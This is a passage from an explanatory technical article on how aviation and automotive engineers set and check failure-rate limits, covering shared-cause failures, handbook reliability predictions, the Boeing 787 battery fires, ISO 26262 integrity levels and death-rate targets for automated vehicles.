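| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

If even one failure in a thousand is shared between channels, adding a third channel makes almost no difference. Making each of two channels ten times as reliable reduces the risk from independent failures a hundredfold, but it reduces the risk from shared failures only tenfold, and only if shared failures become rarer in the same proportion.

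The drone design leaves out this term. Giacomossi and colleagues give each of two navigation channels a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, square it to get 10⁻⁸, and conclude that the rate of losing both is a tenth of their limit of 10⁻⁷. If 1% of failures disabled both channels, the rate would be about 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit. The design meets the limit only if the channels share no more than about 9 in 10,000 failures. The drone makes a forced landing when navigation degrades, which helps if one channel fails before the other but not if both fail at once.

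Their fault tree for a collision between two drones relies on independence in a similar way. The drones collide only if both the swarm's cooperative planning and each drone's reactive avoidance fail. But the planning and collision-avoidance software both run on the drone's single mission computer, so much of this protection depends on that computer. If it stops, the safety monitor has to detect the failure and put the drone into a safe mode.

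Engineers can rarely measure the shared fraction directly. Two channels that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour can stay near the catastrophic limit only if no more than about 0.01% of their failures are shared. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would need records of some 30,000 channel failures, none of them shared. With two channels per airplane, collecting those records would take about 1.5 billion flight hours, comparable to the total flown by the most successful airliner types over their whole service life.

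### Searching for shared causes

Engineers cannot measure independence well enough, so they look for reasons it might not hold. The FAA describes three kinds of study for doing this, which ARP4761 also covers.

**Zonal safety analysis** examines the airplane one physical area at a time. A fault tree can show two cables in separate branches even though they run through the same clamp under a leaking pipe. Engineers check the clearances between equipment, the rules for routing and supporting wiring, and whether maintenance on one system could damage another.

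**Particular risk analysis** starts from an event outside the systems under study, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a lightning strike or a bird strike. Engineers trace what the event could damage, directly or through a chain of further failures. If tyre fragments could cut both channels' wiring, the engineers might move one cable or add a shield.

**Common mode analysis** identifies shared causes that could produce the failures combined under the fault tree's AND gates. Two channels might contain capacitors from the same faulty batch, overheat when the same cooling fan stops, or receive data from the same sensor. The same mechanic might also have installed both wrongly. Using a different type of processor in each channel removes some shared causes, though separately written software can still contain the same mistake.

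These studies mainly lead to design changes, such as a second cable route, rather than to a number for the fault tree. Some outside events do have accepted probabilities. For example, the FAA allows manufacturers to use 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment. If every such fire burned through the wiring of both channels, the failure rate from fires alone would be 35 times the catastrophic limit, however reliable the channels were, so the wiring would have to be moved.

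Many other shared causes, including maintenance errors, have no usable rate. Nobody knows, for example, how often two supposedly different designs contain the same mistake. Engineers also cannot estimate the rate of a shared cause that none of them has thought of, even though they can confirm specific precautions, such as two cables being two metres apart. A calculated rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for two channels therefore depends on an unstated assumption that all the remaining shared causes together are rarer than that.

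The FAA deals with part of this problem by treating a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If losing both channels would be catastrophic and they share a power supply, the manufacturer has to remove the shared supply or provide another way to keep the airplane safe, even if the tree's total failure rate, including the supply's, is small. The rule does not forbid single failures from causing hazardous or major failure conditions, so in those cases the shared supply may stay if the total, including its failure rate, meets the limit.

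## How well component failure rates are predicted

The failure rates at the bottom of a fault tree come from service records, laboratory tests or a handbook formula, and errors in them can grow when the rates are combined. If each of two independent channels fails three times as often as predicted, the probability of losing both is nine times the calculated value, but the FAA's tolerance for a catastrophic failure condition is only a factor of three.

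### Service records and laboratory tests

Engineers estimate a component's failure rate from service records by dividing the number of failures by the hours of operation. Four failures in ten million hours give a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If nothing has failed, the record gives only an upper bound, which is about 3 divided by the hours at 95% confidence. After ten million hours without a failure, the rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

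New parts have no service record, so manufacturers run them at high temperature to make them fail sooner. They often convert the result to normal use with the Arrhenius model, which describes how heat speeds up a chemical or physical process:

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and E, the activation energy, measures how sensitive a failure mechanism is to heat. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the mechanism acts about 78 times faster in a test at 125 °C than in use at 55 °C. If 1,000 parts survive 1,000 hours of this test, this is equivalent to about 78 million hours of normal use, which puts the failure rate below about 39 per billion hours at 95% confidence. With an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, the same result only puts the rate below about 134 per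 billion hours.

Kosinski, Schow and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE) Parts*, recommend service data as the best source of failure rates for satellites, followed by life tests and then handbooks. They warn that suppliers' test results typically cover the silicon but not the package around it, so engineers have to add a failure rate for the package.

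### A handbook calculation

The best-known handbook is MIL-HDBK-217, the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991). Its authors fitted formulas to past failure data. For an ordinary transistor, engineers multiply a base rate by five factors:

λ = λ_b × π_T × π_R × π_S × π_Q × π_E

The values below are illustrative, not taken from the handbook.

| Term | What it represents | Value |
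|---|---|---|
| λ_b | Base rate, in failures per million hours | 0.001 |
| π_T | Temperature | 2 |
| π_R | Power rating | 1.5 |
| π_S | Voltage stress | 0.5 |
| π_Q | Quality | 2 |
| π_E | Environment | 10 |

0.001 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 0.03 failures per million hours

Engineers often express such rates in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours. This transistor has a rate of 30 FIT, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 1 FIT, so a single transistor can have 30 times the failure rate allowed for the whole condition.

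The inverse of a constant failure rate is the mean time between failures (MTBF), here about 33 million hours, or 3,800 years. This means that among a million such transistors, none of them worn out, about one will fail every 33 hours, not that a single transistor will last for 3,800 years.

Engineers usually estimate the failure rate of a complete unit by adding up the rates of its parts. A display with 500 parts averaging 20 FIT has a rate of 10,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, the figure used in the earlier display examples. Early in a project, before engineers know the stress on each part, they can use a simpler "parts count" method with generic rates. The Department of Defense says this method usually gives a more pessimistic result.

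The formula multiplies six numbers, so if each were 50% too high, the calculated rate would be more than 11 times the correct value. The formulas can also be very inaccurate for parts unlike those in the original data. When engineers extended a 1970s version of the handbook to a newer 64K memory chip, they calculated a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

### Predictions compared with experience

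The memory chip example comes from *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix by Peter, Das and Pecht to a 2015 US National Research Council report. The three University of Maryland engineers want the Department of Defense to cancel the handbook. The appendix presents their conclusions, not the council's.

They list 14 electronic products for which earlier studies had compared the handbook or a similar method with experience. The measured MTBF ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the prediction, with a median of about 4. Twelve of the 14 products were more reliable than predicted. The two exceptions, an audio selector and a bleed air controller, were both aircraft equipment. These 14 are not a random sample, and Pecht co-wrote some of the studies. (The text of the critique also puts the error for some office computers at three orders of magnitude, but the table gives ratios of only 7.5 and 11.8.)

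Predictions for military equipment have tended to err in the other direction. In 1987, the US Army tested radios from nine vendors. The table shows the results as Peter and colleagues reproduce them, with the ratios added.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
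| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Six of the nine radios failed more often than predicted. Vendors D and E predicted the same mean time between failures, but the actual figure for D's radio was 12 times that for E's.

A 2013 survey by Jais and colleagues at the Army's systems analysis agency covered a wider range of defence equipment, from communications devices to missile launchers. The survey included only systems whose developers had relied purely on MIL-HDBK-217 or its descendants. The predicted mean time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the value achieved in tests or service.

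Part of the gap arises because the handbook covers only failures of parts. Two surveys from the 1990s attributed just 22% and 16% of electronic system failures to parts, and the rest to causes such as design, manufacturing and software. Even a perfect prediction of part failures would therefore overstate the MTBF for all failures by a factor of about 4.5 to 6. That could explain the results for vendors D, G and H, but not a factor of 39 or 218.

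The aircraft calculation leaves out design errors, so the fairest test of it would count only random hardware failures in service. The comparisons here don't consistently separate those failures from others, so they show that handbook predictions are unreliable, but not exactly how large the error is in an aircraft fault tree.

### A correct rate with the wrong assumptions

A failure rate that was right for the conditions in which engineers measured it can also give a wrong prediction when the component is used differently. Peter and colleagues point out that MIL-HDBK-217 has a factor for steady temperature but no input for temperature changes, which can crack solder joints. A unit that warms up and cools down once per flight goes through ten times as many cycles per flight hour on one-hour flights as on ten-hour flights. The handbook would give the same rate for both if the operating temperature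 were the same.

Wear is another reason, because the usual handbook methods give a constant failure rate. Engineers disagree about how much this matters for electronics. Peter and colleagues consider the constant rate a fundamental flaw, and cite studies in which transistors under high temperatures and strong electric fields failed more often as they aged. Kosinski and colleagues report that wear-out has historically not been a problem for electronic parts, even on 15-year satellite missions, but they advise checking newer types. Both views can be right, since a part that outlasts its mission at one level of stress may wear out early at another.

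Mistaken assumptions about maintenance can matter just as much. The earlier backup fails silently at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. If the check detects every failure, the backup is dead about 0.5% of the time. If the check misses one in ten failures, those failures accumulate, and over a 60,000-hour life the backup is dead about 3.4% of the time on average. This makes the risk nearly seven times as high, even though the predicted failure rate is correct.

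### Newer methods

The Department of Defense last revised MIL-HDBK-217 in 1995, with a notice on the cover telling readers to use the handbook for guidance only and not to cite it as a requirement. The US Army later barred it from requests for bids. The standards.ie catalogue entry *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022) still lists a notice validating the handbook as current. Kosinski and colleagues say that satellite projects still commonly use it, although the industry knows that it produces incorrect rates.

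One alternative is FIDES, a method that French aerospace and defence companies, including Airbus and Thales, developed for the French defence ministry. Engineers using it describe the phases of a product's life, including storage, transport and maintenance, and the stresses in each. They also audit how well the manufacturer designs and builds the product. Peter and colleagues group FIDES with the descendants of MIL-HDBK-217, but it is the only one of the five methods they compare that identifies failure mechanisms.

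The current FIDES guide is the 2022 edition, which came out in English in July 2023. According to a post on the project's website, *FIDES 2022 French Guide Release And now English* (tourtelier_d, 2023), the formulas now use the full length of the mission profile instead of a fixed year of 8,760 hours, and the guide covers new categories of package. These changes address known weaknesses in the inputs, but only comparison with failure rates in service can show whether the predicted rates are more accurate. FIDES also offers papers from a 2024 European Space Agency conference on adapting reliability prediction for space.

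Telcordia SR-332, from the telecommunications industry, and 217Plus, an unofficial successor to MIL-HDBK-217, let engineers combine the handbook's rates with their own test and service data. In 2025, the International Electrotechnical Commission published *Electric components*, a technical report on failure rates at reference conditions.

Peter and colleagues would replace all such handbooks with "physics of failure," in which engineers model each mechanism, such as the growth of a crack in a solder joint, and calculate when it will cause a failure. This shows a designer what to change, but it requires detailed knowledge of how people will use the product, and combining many mechanisms into one figure for a complex system is difficult. Kosinski and colleagues, more practically, recommend that engineers use the most directly applicable data they have and turn to a handbook when they have nothing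 better.

### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 has a main battery and a battery for the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that supplies power on the ground. Both are lithium-ion batteries of the same model. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found the APU battery on fire. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the American 787s.

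Both failures involved venting, in which a battery cell releases hot gas or electrolyte. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that venting would happen about once in 10 million flight hours, but both failures happened before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

If the estimate was right, the expected number of events in that time was 52,000 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0052. For independent events at a constant rate, the chance of two or more when the expected number is m is:

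P = 1 − exp(−m) × (1 + m) ≈ m² ÷ 2

This gives about 1 in 74,000. The answer depends on whether the estimate applies to a whole airplane, each battery or each of a battery's eight cells.

| Estimate applies to | Expected events | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each airplane | 0.0052 | 1 in 74,000 |
| Each battery (two per airplane) | 0.0104 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Each cell (16 per airplane) | 0.083 | 1 in 305 |

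The NTSB describes the figure as a rate for the battery, so the middle row is probably the best reading. The batteries also work on the ground, and flight hours don't include that time. Doubling the hours to allow for this would raise the probability in the middle row to about 1 in 4,700, which is still far too low for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

The observed rate was one event per 26,000 flight hours, which is 385 times the estimate for a whole airplane. Two events are too few to establish the rate precisely, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is nearly 50 times the estimate.

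The estimate came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which knew of no failures among about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use. This may have been enough data to support a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The cells would fill 1,750 batteries, which would accumulate about 31 million battery-hours if they all ran continuously for two years. If none failed in that time, the rate would be below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, provided that the cells face the same conditions on an airplane.

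The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two uses. Cells on an airplane, for example, go through changes in altitude and may have a different pattern of charging and discharging. Two earlier battery failures in the 787 programme had also been warnings. A development battery caught fire while charging in 2006, and another vented during a test in 2009. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit in both.

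Boeing made a more serious mistake about the effect of such a short circuit. It knew that the cell could overheat and vent, but assumed that the other cells would not do the same and that there would be no fire. It therefore classed the failure as hazardous, and its estimate just met the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for that class. Boeing classed venting with fire as catastrophic, but recognised only overcharging as a cause, and designed protections to keep the rate of overcharging below 10⁻⁹. In Boston, one cell short-circuited without any overcharging, and the heat spread to the other seven. Even if the estimated rate had been correct, it would have been 100 times too high for a failure that could cause a fire.

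Boeing's assumption rested mainly on one test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell smoked, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. However, GS Yuasa tested an early version of the battery, at the temperature of a typical flight instead of the 70 °C maximum, and without the electrical grounding it would have on the airplane. After the Boston fire, investigators repeated the test at 70 °C, and the overheating spread to every cell. In three similar Japanese tests, overheating spread in both grounded batteries, including one at only 30 °C, but not in the ungrounded one.

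The NTSB found several possible sources of short circuits, including wrinkles in the cells' metal foil, debris from welding and heat from a poor electrical joint. Its statement of probable cause, quoted by FlightGlobal, faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing. Boeing then added insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents outside the airplane. The enclosure is a better safeguard than a revised estimate of the failure rate because it should protect the airplane even if cells fail more often than expected.

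### Reading a calculated 10⁻⁹

Defenders of reliability prediction can reply that its main purpose is to guide design, not to forecast failures. The Department of Defense describes MIL-HDBK-217 as a common basis for comparing designs and a tool for making equipment more reliable. Kosinski and colleagues call the results a "figure of merit" for choosing between options. For example, if one hot transistor accounts for 40% of a unit's predicted failure rate, an engineer has good reason to cool it even if the predicted total is wrong.

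This defence is stronger for changes within one design than for choosing between suppliers. For the nine Army radios, the rank correlation between predicted and observed MTBF is about 0.54, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. With so few radios, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Jais and colleagues also concluded that handbook predictions could not support comparisons between systems. Peter and colleagues object even to using them within a design, because the formulas lead engineers to lower the steady temperature when temperature changes may cause more damage.

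A fault tree multiplies the probabilities of failures that must occur together, so if every rate is wrong by the same factor, the result is wrong by a larger one. In the FAA's worked example, the calculated probability was 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. If every part failed four times as often as assumed, each pair of failures would be 16 times as likely and the one set of three failures 64 times as likely, raising the total to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 16 times the limit. If every part failed a quarter as often as assumed, the total would be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The median error for the 14 products was fourfold, and in this example the result with rates four times too low is about 300 times the result with rates four times too high.

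To deal with this uncertainty, the FAA asks manufacturers to justify their data and to allow for differences in design, duty cycle and environment when they rely on experience with similar parts. If they cannot validate something critical, they should make the analysis more conservative or show that the conclusion would hold anyway. The draft guidance Boeing used for the 787 gave similar advice, but according to the NTSB, Boeing did not follow it for the battery, and reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed the problem.

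On this defence, a calculated 10⁻⁹ per hour is therefore an estimate rather than a measured frequency. It covers the known combinations of hardware failures and assumes that the failure rates and check intervals are right and that the failures are independent. The calculation gives a better reason to reject a design than to accept one. If a pair of failures has a calculated probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and both failure rates are 12 times too high, the true figure is still about 7 × 10⁻⁹, well over the limit for catastrophic failures. A result of 10⁻⁹ has no such margin because it is already at the limit, and any failure mechanism missing from the fault tree can only increase the true figure.

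Airlines can check the predicted rates of individual components once the airplane is flying. In ten million hours, a unit with a predicted rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour should fail about 100 times, so a fourfold error would be obvious. The FAA suggests collecting such data after certification to relax assumptions that proved too cautious, for example by lengthening the time between checks. The same data could also show that checks need to be more frequent.

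## Limits per driving hour

Car makers and regulators also set limits such as 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ per hour, but these figures can refer to three different rates. Suppose a car on a motorway suddenly and unnecessarily brakes at full force. The cause might be a broken part in the brake controller, or software that misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian. The braking might harm nobody, or a lorry might hit the car and kill someone.

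The table gives illustrative figures for such a car, based on the assumptions that hardware causes the braking once in 100 million hours and software once in 100,000 hours, that another vehicle is close behind 20% of the time, and that one person dies in 1% of those cases.

| Rate | What it counts | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | Unintended full braking due to a random hardware failure | 10⁻⁸ |
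| Hazardous behaviour | Unintended full braking from any cause | 10⁻⁵ |
| Deaths | People who die as a result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The hardware and death rates are similar only by coincidence. Perfect hardware would barely reduce the number of deaths, because software causes 999 out of 1,000 of these events.

### Ratings and hardware targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its numerical limits apply only to random hardware failures. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could create and rate each one in a particular driving situation on three scales.

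| Rating | Severity | Exposure (share of driving time) | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

The three ratings together determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

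Unintended full braking on a motorway could cause a fatal collision from behind, so the severity is 3. Many people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on fast roads with traffic behind them, so the exposure is 4. The driver of the braking car can do little, so controllability depends mainly on the driver behind. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide whenever the reaction time of the driver behind is longer than the gap between the cars in seconds. Someone who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to brake will hit the car in front. Controllability is therefore 3, and the three scores add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D.

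Another team might decide that traffic is dangerously close only 5% of the time, which would lower the exposure to 3 and the hazard to ASIL C. A limiter that cut off unexplained braking after a fraction of a second could also lower the rating. The remaining hazard might have a severity of 2 and a controllability of 2, which gives ASIL B, but the limiter itself would have to meet ASIL D because preventing full braking would depend on it.

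*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach for a lane-keeping system. A simple limit on steering force, built to ASIL D, prevents violent swerves. Drivers can usually correct the gentler errors that remain, so preventing those typically requires only QM.

The ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop the hardware and software, and it also sets the targets for random hardware failures.

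| ASIL | Maximum rate of hardware failures that cause the hazard, per hour | Minimum share of hardware failures that cannot cause it alone and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | 90% (recommended) |
| C | 10⁻⁷ | 97% |
| D | 10⁻⁸ | 99% |

The ASIL D limit is 10 FIT, or ten failures per billion hours. If the brake controller has dangerous failures at a rate of 500 FIT, its monitoring has to catch at least 98% of them to stay within the limit. If the monitoring catches 99%, the controller's undetected failures take up 5 FIT, which leaves 5 FIT for everything else that could trigger the brakes, such as the radar.

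These rates are averages over the life of the vehicle. ISO 26262 describes them as a way to compare a new design with existing ones, not as absolute measures of safety. The standard also lets manufacturers derive targets from field data on similar designs instead.

### Why no ASIL matches an aviation class

Published tables often match ASILs with aviation grades. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts et al., 2019) matches ASIL D with development assurance level B, which aircraft engineers use for hazardous failure conditions. Other tables match it with level A, which is for catastrophic failure conditions. Neither match is exact, because an ASIL and a severity class measure different things.

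An aviation class depends on how bad the effect is, while an ASIL also depends on how common the situation is. A hazard that would almost certainly kill someone is therefore only ASIL A if the situation is very rare (severity 3 + exposure 1 + controllability 3 = 7), and it has no numerical hardware limit. In an airliner, a failure condition that would kill two people is catastrophic even if the situation is unusual, and no single failure may cause it. ISO 26262 restricts such single failures but does not ban them.

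Aircraft engineers either assume that a pilot will respond successfully to a failure or ignore the response, while car engineers grade the driver's chance of success. The hardware limits do not change in even steps with these grades. The limit is ten times looser for ASIL C than for D, the same for B as for C, and absent for A.

Controllability is harder to rate when nobody is driving, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls it "potentially problematic" in that case. A fault that is common, potentially fatal and easy for a driver to correct is ASIL B. In a driverless car, the same fault could be ASIL D because there is no driver to correct it.

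Like the aviation scheme, ISO 26262 sets limits one hazard at a time. Koopman and Widen point out that it does not explicitly require quantifying the vehicle's total risk. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends adding up the risks.

A larger gap is that ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A camera that works as designed may still miss a pedestrian in fog. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, and for automated cars it calls for a risk limit for the whole vehicle.

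### Limits on deaths

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. It requires them to be free of "unreasonable risk," which it defines as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

A footnote suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this results in no unreasonable risk.

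Reid and colleagues give 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2016, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour. The European figure is therefore about 3.5 times stricter than the American average, but far short of the hundredfold or thousandfold improvement that some engineers want.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It added requirements for automated valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h and a duty to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in the car's path. These requirements prepare for unlimited production of cars with this feature, whereas the existing small-series scheme allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year.

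Counting deaths is a poor way to check the limit with so few vehicles. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would log 4.5 million hours a year. At the limit, the expected number of deaths in that year would be 0.45, and the chance of no deaths would be about 64%. A single death would not prove that the shuttles exceeded the limit.

The United Nations relies less on numbers. In June 2026 its forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver," as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

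There are two documents, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different treaties. According to the law firm Sidley's note *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the technical regulation does not prescribe a single "bright-line" measure of performance. A co-chair of the drafting group gave a similar account of both texts in the session reports on UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument with evidence) and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

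The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. The draft becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

The phrase "competent and careful" also needs interpretation. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply it, either by modelling a reference driver or by specifying good behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule with different death rates.

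Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has argued for a much stricter target. In 2017 its engineers estimated that human driving causes about 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour and proposed a limit of 10⁻⁹ for automated cars, because they thought society would accept deaths caused by machines only if these were about a thousand times rarer. They also cited the low failure rates that people expect of airbags and aircraft.

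The aviation comparison is misleading because the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to a single failure condition. The original British target for all of an airplane's systems combined was 10⁻⁷ per hour. Airliners have recently had fatal crashes from all causes at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a car that met Mobileye's target would have fatal crashes roughly 100 times less often per hour than an airliner.

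The argument from public acceptance is stronger, but the evidence does not clearly support a factor of a thousand. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which people found automated cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement.

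### How BMW turns deaths into limits on behaviour

To apply a limit on deaths, an engineer has to convert it into a limit on how often a car may fail to brake. Werling of BMW and his co-authors describe how the company did this for its first Level 3 system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when alerted. The paper uses illustrative numbers to explain the method, so they don't measure how safe the car is.

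The limits start from "positive risk balance," which means that using the system should reduce risk on average. Engineers estimate how often human drivers cause harm in the same conditions. In the example, a billion hours of manual driving in traffic jams lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. That is 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries and deaths combined per hour.

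The system must do better than human drivers at three levels: all injuries, severe or fatal injuries, and deaths alone. BMW adds a safety factor and excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Although BMW and the EU both aim to match or beat human drivers, the limit on deaths in this example is at least ten times stricter than the EU's indicative figure, because traffic jams are slow and fewer people die in them.

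Engineers then give each hazardous scenario a share of the total. For scenarios that arise suddenly, they use this formula:

deaths per hour = scenarios per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(death)

Each P is the probability of an event, given the events before it. Suppose a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane and the car in front steers around it. This happens once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. If the automated car does not react, it always hits the stopped vehicle, and one in ten such collisions is fatal. A car that never reacted would cause 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour.

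The engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human total. The highest acceptable probability that the car fails to react is then:

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may therefore miss the stopped vehicle once in two million encounters. The limit on hazardous behaviour is 0.02 × (5 × 10⁻⁷), or 10⁻⁸ per hour. This equals the hardware limit for ASIL D, but Werling and colleagues rate the hazard as ASIL B because the situation is uncommon. Engineers therefore cannot determine an ASIL from a behaviour rate alone.

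Some scenarios lead to no requirement. For example, a tree might fall between the car and the one in front, but this is so rare that a car that did not react would cause only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe or fatal injuries per hour, which BMW's engineers can accept. At the other extreme, if automatic lane changes need a failure rate that the sensors cannot achieve, the engineers can drop the feature.

To meet the limit for the blocked lane, the example design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes if any two of them detect an obstacle. In a simplified calculation for a similar design, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Allowing for the limited data, the engineers estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

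p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This takes about a hundredth of the data needed to establish the same figure by testing the whole system. However, the figure is still 22 times the limit for the blocked lane, and it assumes that the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray, for example, blinded two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the probability would rise about tenfold. BMW's engineers train the three channels on separate data to make shared failures less likely, and analyse dependence between the sensors separately.

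For the final check, they measure how late or inaccurately each sensor detects objects, run many random versions of each scenario in simulation, and add up the risk. The total must stay within the original limits. They also calculate which uncertain inputs affect the result most, to decide where to improve the design or collect more data. After release, BMW monitors the cars and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

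This calculation is more complete than a hardware fault tree because it includes errors from working sensors. But it leaves out software bugs, which BMW addresses through the development methods in ISO 26262. It also covers only the scenarios on the list, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method that guarantees a complete list.

### An aviation-style budget for knowing where the car is

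Reid and colleagues, who worked at Ford, continued the division down to a single function, localization, which is the car's estimate of its own position and orientation. The system also calculates an upper bound on its error, and it fails dangerously when the true error exceeds that bound. The car may then drift out of its lane while the system reports no fault.

Their budget has five steps:

1. American airliners averaged 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile from 2010 to 2015. Converted to fatal crashes and rounded down, the target for cars is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile.
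2. About one crash in 100 is fatal, so the car may have 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per mile.
3. Half of these go to the vehicle itself, including its brakes and tyres, and half to the automated driver, which leaves 10⁻⁸ for each.
4. Localization receives a tenth of the automated driver's share, or 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors carry through to planning and control.
5. At speeds of 10 to 85 miles per hour, this is 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The engineers choose 10⁻⁸.

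The result equals the ISO 26262 hardware limit for ASIL D, and the paper treats this as support for the target. But the localization budget also covers software failures, so a system could meet the hardware limit and still miss the target by a wide margin.

Some of the steps are rough. The target is supposed to represent a hundredfold improvement in road safety, but the paper's figures for cars and airliners differ by a factor of only 47. The one-in-100 ratio comes from crashes that drivers reported to the police, and leaving the lane at 85 miles per hour may be more dangerous than the average crash. However, many failures will cause no crash, which makes the budget stricter than necessary.

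Measuring risk per mile instead of per hour matters more. An airliner that averages 450 miles per hour and has 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile has about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A car that averages 30 miles per hour and has the same rate per mile has 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. To match the airliner's death rate per mile, a car therefore needs a death rate per hour 15 times lower than the airliner's.

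### What the limits permit across all cars

People drive for far more hours than airliners fly. Reid and colleagues report about 3.0 trillion miles a year on American roads from 2010 to 2015, and the total is now roughly 3.3 trillion. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is 110 billion hours a year. It would be about 130 billion at 25 miles per hour, or 80 billion at 40. Airlines worldwide make about 40 million flights a year, or about 80 million hours if the average flight lasts two hours.

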